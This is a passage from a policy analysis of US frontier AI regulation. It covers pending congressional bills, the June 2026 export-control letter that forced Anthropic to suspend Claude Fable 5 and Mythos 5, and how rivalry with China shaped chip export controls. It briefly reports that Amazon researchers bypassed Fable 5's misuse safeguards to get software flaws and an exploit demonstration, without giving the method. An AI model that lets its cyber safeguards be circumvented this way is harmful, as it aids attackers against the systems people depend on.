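
A government power to slow a developer's progress would be much more intrusive than anything in the state laws. The bill's main weakness is that most duties would start late, in December 2028 if Congress passed it in June 2027. Some delay is hard to avoid, because CAISI would have to write standards and hire evaluators, whereas BIS already had licensing staff when it wrote the chip rules. The emergency power would cover part of the gap.

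The sponsors present the SAFE AI Act as a minimum that states can exceed. Maloy says it leaves room for Utah, her own state, to set further safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). None of the three bills preempts state law, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. It is a change for Trahan, who had backed preemption in June and July. But four of the five sponsors are Democrats, and the Senate's Republican leaders had wanted to override state laws only three months earlier.

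None of the bills is likely to pass soon, and any that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will control the next Congress, so the bills will have better prospects if their sponsors reintroduce them, but President Trump could still veto them. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that some Democrats feared Republicans would push through their own bill before the handover, although the Senate talks appeared far from a deal.

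### What binds a developer today

California's SB 53 is the main frontier safety rule in force in the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there, and they must publish their frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents to the state. New York's law will impose similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027. Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, which would be a stricter rule but would apply only to that company.

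No act of Congress requires a developer to test a frontier model for catastrophic risks, let outsiders examine it, or hold it back if it fails a test. The state frontier laws do not let officials block a release either. General laws on negligence, fraud and consumer protection cover AI companies, but courts usually apply them after the harm has occurred.

The voluntary measures may have more force in practice than in law. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release in effect formalises the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, companies already treat the government's consent as necessary, although neither the June order nor the September accord requires it. One reason may be that the administration has shown it can restrict a model by other legal means.

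## When export law was used against an American AI model

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's AI models with the kind of letter it had earlier sent to Nvidia about chips. Anthropic took both models offline for every user in response, and the government did not fully lift the controls for 18 days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's alert *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the restrictions as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

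### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong protections against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. The company had tested Fable 5 with the government before the release, and a person close to the company said officials had approved it, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

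Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration told Anthropic about the problem, but that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, did not consider it serious and refused to fix it.

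At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for a breach. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

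### How a limit on foreigners reached everyone

Lutnick cited two legal powers, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The first, a section of ECRA, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this section before. The second, in the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

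BIS can use the second power by sending an is-informed letter, and it sent this one without formally consulting other departments. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

The deemed-export rule then extended the restriction to people inside the United States. Under the department's reading, if a French citizen on a student visa in Chicago asked Fable 5 to correct some code, Anthropic would be exporting the model to France and would need a licence. It would not need one if an American student made the same request.

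Anthropic had no reliable way to tell American users from foreign ones in real time. It also sold access to other companies, which built the models into their own software, so a request might come from a foreign employee or contractor of an American customer. Trying to serve only Americans would have risked an offence every time the company mistook a foreigner for an American, so it shut the models down for everyone.

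### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Anthropic's users never received a copy of either model. They sent questions over the internet to computers that ran it, and got answers back. Lawyers therefore disagreed about what, if anything, Anthropic was exporting. The possible answers have different consequences:

| What might count as the export | Whom a control would affect | Main difficulty |
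|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with the weights | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Particular dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive them | The letter restricted whole models, not types of answer |
| Any use of the model | All foreign users | BIS had long treated remote use of software as outside export law |

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the government's authority "facially plausible". He found that the model's weights fit the regulations best because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights alone would mainly have kept foreign researchers at Anthropic from their work, and some of them might have been needed to fix the problem that worried the government. He also thought the regulations might cover some of the model's answers, since they define "technology" to include information necessary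 for developing or using controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks.

The letter's broad scope depended on its hardest claim to defend, that any use is an export. That claim contradicted BIS's advisory opinions on remote access, which were still on the agency's website in June 2026. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act in January also suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked the power to regulate remote access.

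Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses the government's best reply, that a foreign company could use distillation to acquire some of the technology without seeing the weights. Anthropic itself had warned that DeepSeek and other foreign developers were doing this.

The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, which computers run, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code. The essay argues that if this possibility doesn't make sharing object code an export, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make using a model an export either. The comparison is persuasive about the existing regulations, but it doesn't show that distillation is harmless. It therefore supports changing the regulations more than it supports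 leaving foreign access unrestricted.

The order's scope was also hard to match to the powers behind it. The military-intelligence provision concerns users tied to certain countries, but the order covered everyone from Canada to Japan. Even the abandoned control on model weights would not have restricted online access. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that ECRA requires for identifying an emerging technology. Their twelve questions, listed in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), included one about the evidence for a military-intelligence risk.

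Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court to cancel the order (The Next Web (2026)). The government lifted the controls a week later, before the court had ruled on whether the order was lawful.

### The dispute over the risk

The administration presented the letter as a last resort. Sacks said that the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had put a consumer product ahead of safety. Kessler denied that the government had acted on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, and said it had evaluated the risks of the model's spread. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026) sets out the legal case for acting quickly, which is that officials who suspect that foreigners can reach a dangerous capability should stop the export first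 and settle the technical argument later.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the problem was narrow and that the flaws Fable 5 had found were minor. It argued that no company could make safeguards perfect, so recalling a model over such a weakness would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

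Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in these test results, but other researchers could check them against models already on sale. The government's case is harder to assess because Lutnick's letter gave no technical details and, according to Anthropic, officials had described their evidence to the company only verbally.

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two standards a government might use to restrict AI models. Under an incremental-risk standard, officials restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something that existing models do not. Under a capability standard, they restrict any model with a dangerous ability, however common that ability is. The capability standard is easier to administer and lets officials act before an ability has spread, but it could cover nearly every frontier model.

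Anthropic argued that Fable 5 failed the first test. A capability standard could still justify the order, but it would also have justified restricting competitors' models, which the government reportedly had no plans to do. The Cato Institute cited this inconsistency in its criticism. Officials may have been reacting to the company's conduct as much as to the model. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns.

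Another possible explanation is retaliation. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company was challenging in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, but Sacks denied that they were connected to the dispute. The quick settlement and the White House's similar request to OpenAI soon afterward suggest that retaliation was not the whole explanation, though it may have made officials less willing to give Anthropic more time.

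Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that two days before the letter, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The company wanted any power to block models to rest on a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said the June order did not meet that test. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objected that the order amounted to mandatory preclearance, which the president's separate order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed.

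### How the controls ended

The government reopened access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a set of approved American organisations, including their foreign employees. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back before Fable 5. Mythos 5 had few users, who were known to the government, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

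On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had worked with the government on another safeguard, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but would also make Fable 5 refuse more harmless programming requests. It also reported that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they did rate the old safeguards that highly, it is less clear why the department had needed a worldwide ban.

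In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised to give officials early access to major new models and to provide staff and computing power for government testing.

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

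### Government review of later models

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. The government had not previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed. According to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, the company called the arrangement voluntary but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

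The administration lifted the limits on GPT-5.6 in early July. A White House official then denied having cleared the model, saying that no such permission "is required or granted" (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). A few days earlier, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Both statements can be true in a narrow legal sense, because Fable 5 was under a licence requirement and GPT-5.6 was not. In practice, each company waited for officials before offering its model to the general public.

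Two people told CNBC that by mid-July the administration was also deciding which organisations could use the newest models first (CNBC report in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices. The White House again denied that it gave approvals.

Kessler's testimony that month helps explain why a developer might not feel free to refuse. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary route.

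The administration completed its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it. When GPT-6 Astra was released on 3 September, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said the government had asked for no changes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and asked which models it covered.

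No statute or regulation required OpenAI to submit either model. The pressure to do so came partly from the threat of another is-informed letter. Such a threat can work even if a court would overturn the letter, because a company would lose weeks or months of sales while it waited for a ruling.

### Whether China was the motive

Lutnick told Anthropic that its models might reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. This is the clearest official reference to China, but it is weak evidence of motive, because one of the regulations he relied on applies only to that kind of risk. He would have had to mention the risk whatever his main reason was.

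Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that, according to a person familiar with the matter, the administration acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The source did not identify the group or explain how it got in. Anthropic, which bans use of its products from within China, said officials had never raised the matter in their talks about the order.

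The sequence of events suggests that Amazon's report was a stronger motive than China. Officials learned of the weakness in Fable 5, failed to get the changes they wanted and sent the letter. Sacks gave the same reasons, and the government withdrew the controls after Anthropic dealt with the weakness. China may have made officials more worried about who would exploit the weakness. On the public record, China was at most a contributing motive, although the government's legal power to act was based on fear of foreign adversaries.

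### A binding order without a safety standard

The June letter was a binding rule on a frontier developer, issued without a vote in Congress. It created a legal duty with criminal penalties, applied without Anthropic's consent, and changed the company's conduct within hours.

But export law concerns foreign access, not safety in general. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could lawfully have kept Fable 5 running for Americans without fixing the weakness in its safeguards, and an American criminal could have exploited that weakness. A developer that prepares such checks in advance might respond to a future letter by cutting off its foreign customers and continuing to serve Americans. A licence requirement of this kind also doesn't oblige a developer to test a model before release, and it doesn't prevent the developer's American staff from using a dangerous model internally.

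Other developers also could not tell from the order what they had to do. Lutnick's letters did not specify which test result would lead to a ban, whereas California's SB 53 specifies what a company must publish and report. Hoefer notes that CAISI already evaluates frontier models, but that no published standard connects its findings to restrictions.

Discretion can help when a danger is new, because officials can act before anyone has written a suitable rule. But it also lets them restrict one company and leave alone a competitor with a similar model, and without a published standard it is hard to show that the difference was unfair. Rozenshtein concluded that if the federal government wanted to switch frontier models on and off, Congress would have to set meaningful standards and a defined process. The MONITOR Act, with its requirement of approval before release, is one attempt to do that.

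At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler told Self he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

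## The argument that rivalry with China made the rules binding

As the order against Anthropic showed, a reference to China in a legal text is weak evidence that China was the reason for the rule. The chip controls need the same caution, because the usual explanation for them depends on what officials believed about China. It has four steps:

1. US officials came to see AI computing power as decisive in a contest with China.
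2. That belief led them to choose legal prohibition over voluntary measures.
3. For frontier safety rules, the same rivalry gave officials no motive to act, or counted against acting.
4. Rivalry therefore explains why the chip controls became binding while most safety rules did not.

### What officials said about computing power

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, in the same defence act that contained ECRA. The commission, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published its final report in March 2021. In the chapter on export controls, *Technology Protection*, it argued that the United States should use the controls to slow its competitors' efforts to build their own sensitive industries, as well as to deny them particular equipment. It wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in designing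 and making the most advanced chips.

But the commission did not propose the ban on AI chips that followed. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips could badly damage the American chip industry and make the country less competitive. The commission recommended a presumption of denial for exports of high-end lithography machines, which only the United States and a few allies could supply. It recommended that sellers of the most powerful AI chips certify that the chips would not be used for human rights abuses and report their sales to BIS every quarter.

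Eighteen months later the White House had a more ambitious goal. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, told a technology conference that the government had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He also cited the recent restrictions on Russia as evidence that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time.

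In that passage Sullivan spoke of "competitors" in general and treated AI as one of several important computing technologies. He gave the speech on 16 September 2022, after Nvidia had received its letter and three weeks before BIS released the October controls, so he was explaining a policy already under way.

The rules name China. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security cited China's stated aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. It described Chinese use of advanced computing in military planning, electronic warfare, the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and mass surveillance. AI was only one of these concerns, and much of the bureau's reasoning was about supercomputers. A year later the bureau put more emphasis on AI, explaining that models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons.

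BIS would probably have given national security reasons whatever its motive, because ECRA controls have to serve national security or foreign policy. Sullivan's speech is better evidence, since he did not have to justify a regulation. Together these texts support a weaker version of the first premise, that by autumn 2022 senior officials thought advanced chips mattered enough to China's military strength that the United States should withhold them. None of the texts calls AI computing power decisive.

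### Why officials wanted more than promises

Rivalry gave officials a reason to distrust buyers' assurances. China's policy of military-civil fusion breaks down barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces. When BIS restricted Americans' help with advanced chipmaking in 2022, it argued that this policy made it harder to tell what the chips were for. It therefore required a licence even when the American supplier did not know their intended use.

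Competition would also have weakened a voluntary agreement among sellers. If Nvidia had promised not to sell its best chips to China, AMD could have taken the orders.

Fear of China made some legal duty likely, but it did not determine how strict that duty would be. The commission had started from the same rivalry and reached a much milder rule. Under its plan, Nvidia could have sold 10,000 A100s to a Chinese cloud company by making the certification, shipping the chips and listing the sale in its next quarterly report. From October 2022, Nvidia would have needed a licence for the same sale, which BIS would have refused by default. The commission's rule would also have been binding, since the certification and the reports were to be compulsory.

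Rivalry with China did not produce rules quickly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the Commerce Department to identify emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. By March 2021 the department had named none under that provision, and the commission called the delay unacceptable.

### The case for selling chips to China

The second premise faced a harder test in 2025, when the administration reversed its ban on selling the H20 to China and then decided to allow the H200. The rivalry was no weaker than in 2022, but many who wanted to sell the chips argued that sales were the better way to win it.

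Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put it most bluntly when he said he wanted to sell Chinese developers enough that they "get addicted to the American technology stack", as Rabello reported in *Lutnick* (2025). A stack is the chips, software and applications that a developer builds on.

The argument depends largely on CUDA, the software developers use to program Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has refined it for almost two decades and supplies large libraries of ready-made code with it. A Chinese company whose programs rely on CUDA would have to rewrite and retest many of them to switch to Huawei's chips, so each purchase from Nvidia makes another more likely. The sales also fund Nvidia's research and take customers from Huawei, which needs their money and feedback to improve its chips.

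Jensen Huang argued that the controls were having the opposite effect because they had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, according to Semafor's *Nvidia CEO says US chip export controls on China are a ‘failure’* (2025). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, also wanted to take market share from Huawei. But he thought the United States should keep its best and latest chips out of China, as Lowe reported in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (2025).

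Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, applied the idea worldwide. He said in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) that "the metric is market share" in the race with China, and one way to measure it might be the amount of AI output that runs on each country's technology. By that standard, the government's cut of Nvidia's sales to China was an odd policy because it took money from the company that was supposed to win the market.

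Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, used similar reasoning for the January 2026 rule. He said in a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) press release that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". President Trump's stated reasons were more domestic. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes him on jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers, so rivalry was not the only motive for loosening the controls.

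### The case for denial

CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) accepts that CUDA ties developers to Nvidia but doubts that the tie would last. It compares selling a chip to selling a generator. A power utility can cut off a customer or raise its prices, but a generator's maker has little control after the sale. Chinese companies could use American chips to build better models now and replace them as domestic chips improve. On this view, Beijing will pay for a domestic chip industry whether or not Nvidia sells to China, so the sales would speed up Chinese AI without slowing Huawei much.

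CNAS takes its best evidence from American developers. Anthropic started on Nvidia's chips and moved most of its computing to other chips, mainly Amazon's. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips. Neither company faced the government pressure to leave Nvidia that Chinese companies face. But both moved to chips that TSMC could make with its best processes. Chinese developers have to switch to chips that are weaker and scarcer, so they may stay with Nvidia for longer than the comparison implies.

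According to Axios, Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that chip sales could reduce the market share Krishnan wanted, because even older American chips help Chinese companies improve models that compete with American ones.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, made a related argument in a July letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Lutnick had defended the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Moolenaar replied that officials should compare it with the chips Chinese companies could buy at home in large numbers, and that it was far better than those. He warned that China could use such chips to build powerful models, give them away and make them the global standard.

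In August, another letter from Moolenaar (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025) proposed a compromise. The United States would sell only chips that were at most slightly better than the best China could mass-produce, and would limit China's total computing power to 10% of the American total. He hoped this would prolong Chinese dependence on American hardware while holding back China's most advanced AI. Pilz and colleagues estimated that China had about 20% as much computing power as the United States in March 2025, so American capacity would have had to double before Washington could approve any sales.

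Beijing's response suggests that dependence is hard to create on purpose. OODA Loop's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* cites a Financial Times report that some senior Chinese leaders called Lutnick's "addicted" remark insulting and that China stepped up its move away from foreign chips. In December 2025, days after President Trump announced the H200 decision, Sacks said that China had worked out the American strategy and was "rejecting our chips" (Bloomberg, *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025). A government that fears dependence can tell its companies not to buy the chips. But while they aren't buying, the sales can't do much for Chinese AI either, which weakens the case that allowing them was dangerous.

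These arguments undermine the second premise as a prediction of how strict the controls will be. The same rivalry supported a ban on the H20 in April 2025 and licences for it by August. Even the official goal became far less demanding. Sullivan had wanted the largest possible lead, but in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that its conditions on H200 sales should ensure that the buyer's country did not exceed American computing capabilities.

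The rivalry did sustain the licence requirement. Lutnick, Sacks and Moolenaar disagreed about which chips China should get, but they all assumed the government would decide. Even when officials loosened the controls, they used licences with enforceable conditions rather than ask Nvidia for voluntary restraint.

### China in the debate over domestic rules

The third premise is partly right about California's SB 1047. OpenAI (2024) told the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that it supported federal regulation that kept the United States in the lead. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), the company argued that only a clear federal framework would preserve the country's advantage over rivals such as China. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, also warned that the bill put American competitiveness at risk.

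Other opponents gave reasons that did not depend on competition with China. Eight House Democrats from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). After the veto, Lofgren repeated in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that rules should rest on empirical data and that the federal government should handle the issue. Newsom also objected mainly to the bill's design. Rivalry with China was one argument against SB 1047, but there is little sign that it decided the outcome.

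China became more prominent in 2025. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May called "Winning the AI Race", speakers used the rivalry to argue against domestic rules and for exports. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, argued that the United States would beat China by innovating faster and that European-style regulation would get in the way. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would be disastrous to make companies get government approval before releasing a model, though two years earlier he had suggested to another Senate panel that the government consider licensing the most capable models. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely.

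In August OpenAI (2025) made the argument to California more directly, writing that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if inconsistent rules burdened their American competitors. It compared imposing such rules to holding back California's aerospace industry during the Space Race. OpenAI asked the state to align its rules with American and European standards, so it did not oppose every rule. Newsom signed SB 53 the following month.

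The strength of OpenAI's argument depends on how much a rule would slow a developer down. A large company can publish a safety framework without delaying a model. But Chinese models lag American ones by an average of only slightly more than six months. If a rule made the company wait six months for approval, a Chinese competitor could nearly catch up with what American customers could use, even if the company's internal research continued.

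President Trump adopted the same reasoning in his December 2025 order against state AI laws. In it, he argued that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. Three days before signing it, he had announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China, which relaxed the administration's main rule on chips for that country.

By late 2026, members of Congress were nevertheless proposing to let the government block unsafe models. Competition with China had not eased, but Mythos and the summer's break-ins had given them reasons to act that had little to do with China. The rivalry can be an argument against domestic rules without stopping Congress from considering them.

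### Rivalry as a reason to regulate developers

Supporters of safety rules have also cited foreign threats. In his reply to OpenAI, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, Wiener pointed to endorsements of the bill from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense. Weber worried that an adversary could steal a powerful model from an American company. The bill would have required developers to protect their models against theft.

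BIS made a similar argument for the diffusion rule's control on model weights, and fear of foreign access was the legal basis for the order against Anthropic. In all three cases, a duty on American developers would have kept something from a foreign adversary. Rivalry is therefore a plausible motive for security rules, but security is only part of what a frontier safety rule is for. Guards and encryption can stop a Chinese intelligence service from copying a model, but they don't stop an American customer from using it to plan a cyberattack, and they don't show whether the model will break into outside systems during a test.

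In an April 2025 essay, Amodei made a broader argument connecting chip controls to AI safety. He argued that if the controls gave the United States a clear lead, it could use part of that lead to learn how AI models work before they became too powerful. He thereby answered the objection that any delay hands the race to China. But without a safety rule, a developer would not have to slow down and could use the extra time to move further ahead of its American competitors.

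### What the rivalry explains

A senator who judges rules only by their effect on the contest with China will usually find chip controls easier to support than frontier safety rules. When BIS refuses a licence for Nvidia's best chips, the immediate effect is to keep them from a Chinese company, and critics have to point to a slower and less certain effect, the growth of Huawei. When a legislature makes an American developer test a model or delay its release, the immediate burden falls on the American side, and the rule's supporters have to show that it will help in the long run.

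The original argument therefore holds only in a narrower form. Rivalry with China is a reason to adopt rules that weaken China, but it can also be a reason to oppose rules that burden American developers. Elizabeth Warren's remark at Huang's Senate hearing fits this narrower claim.

But rivalry with China does not always explain which rules become binding. SB 53 became law even after OpenAI warned California about Chinese competitors. The AI diffusion rule failed even though BIS designed it partly to keep chips from reaching China through other countries. Officials also need the legal authority to act on their concerns. In 2022, those who worried about China already had ECRA, while those who worried about unsafe models had no comparable statute.

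## Explanations other than rivalry, tested across the cases

ECRA gave officials who worried about China a head start, which might by itself explain much of the contrast between the chip controls and the safety rules. Three other facts might do the same: chip controls cost chip sellers more than they cost AI developers, chips are easier to count than dangers, and BIS already ran a licensing system.

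### The power to act without Congress

The Administrative Procedure Act requires most federal agencies to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before making it law. It also lets a company that objects to the final rule ask a court to cancel it, for example because the agency's reasoning was arbitrary. ECRA (50 U.S.C. § 4821) exempts BIS's work under the statute from most of the Act, including the provisions on public comment and court review. The Act still applies to some of that work, including the procedure for imposing civil penalties. A company can still argue in court that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under ECRA, but it can't challenge a rule just for being badly reasoned.

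The section requires the President to notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee before changing the export regulations, and to explain the reasons. It does not let the committees block the change.

The exemption is much older than the contest over AI. The 1979 export statute had a similar one, and the National Academies described that statute as the only major export control statute to shield the Commerce Department's actions from review under the Act. Unlike Section 4821, the 1979 text, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, also said that Congress wanted the public to have a meaningful chance, where practicable, to comment on new controls before they took effect.

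The fate of the GAIN AI Act is the best evidence that this power matters. Negotiators dropped the act's priority for American chip buyers from the defence bill in December 2025, and a month later BIS adopted a similar principle without a vote or prior comment. In November 2026, BIS also restricted remote access without a vote. That rule took effect before the comment period ended, while the House's bill on the subject had still not become law. Agencies often reserve interim final rules for emergencies (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), but they have become a normal way for BIS to control chips.

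The comparison with the GAIN AI Act is imperfect because the administration opposed the Act but wanted the January rule, and that rule also made it easier to sell to China. A larger problem is that delegated power does more to explain how officials acted than why. BIS had the same power from 2018 but did not use it to impose a general control on AI chips until 2022.

Delegated power also better explains how quickly a rule is made than whether it lasts, because Congress usually lets the executive quickly drop the rules it can quickly make. The 2023 reporting duty and the AI diffusion rule both rested on delegated power, and the next administration dropped both without a vote.

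### Who pays for a rule

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or are spread over many. He gave the four combinations names that are still standard, according to the textbook chapter *Assessing the Lay of the Land*:

| | Benefits for a few | Benefits for many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs for a few** | Interest-group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
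| **Costs for many** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

In client politics, an industry wins a subsidy or a protected market, and everyone else pays too little to notice. In entrepreneurial politics, the few companies that would pay for a rule have a strong reason to fight it, while the people who would benefit are not organised, so the rule usually needs a crisis or a politician who makes it a cause. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) repeats Wilson's example of American car-safety laws in the 1960s, which passed despite objections from well-organised businesses.

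Wilson's types alone cannot explain why the chip controls became binding while frontier safety rules stalled, because both belong under entrepreneurial politics. The chip controls impose large costs on Nvidia, AMD and a few toolmakers, and any gain in security is spread over the whole country. A frontier safety rule likewise imposes costs on a few developers, and its benefits are spread just as widely.

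But BIS faced a much less organised industry in 2022 than anyone proposing a federal safety rule did after 2023. According to *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, by Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform, Nvidia returned to federal lobbying in December 2022, two months after BIS released the chip controls. Its trade association could speak for it before then, but the company itself was not well prepared for a political fight. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that AI lobbying as a whole was flat from 2020 to 2022 and rose sharply in 2023. By 2025, more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, had reported lobbying on AI issues.

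The chip controls also had supporters in the industry, including Anthropic's chief executive, who argued publicly for strict controls. AI developers buy chips, so they lose little when Nvidia cannot sell to China, and they may gain if their Chinese competitors fall behind. Chip companies would have no similar reason to support a duty to test models, since Nvidia's sales depend on developers continuing to build.

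#### Lobbying by Nvidia and the developers

Nvidia's federal lobbying spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.95 million in 2025, according to Issue One. OpenAI's rose by about 70% to $2.99 million. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, on subjects including export controls and AI safety standards. The figure below for Nvidia's spending in the second quarter of 2026 comes from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $226,000 Per Day*.

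| Company | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | $5.99 million |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.97 million |
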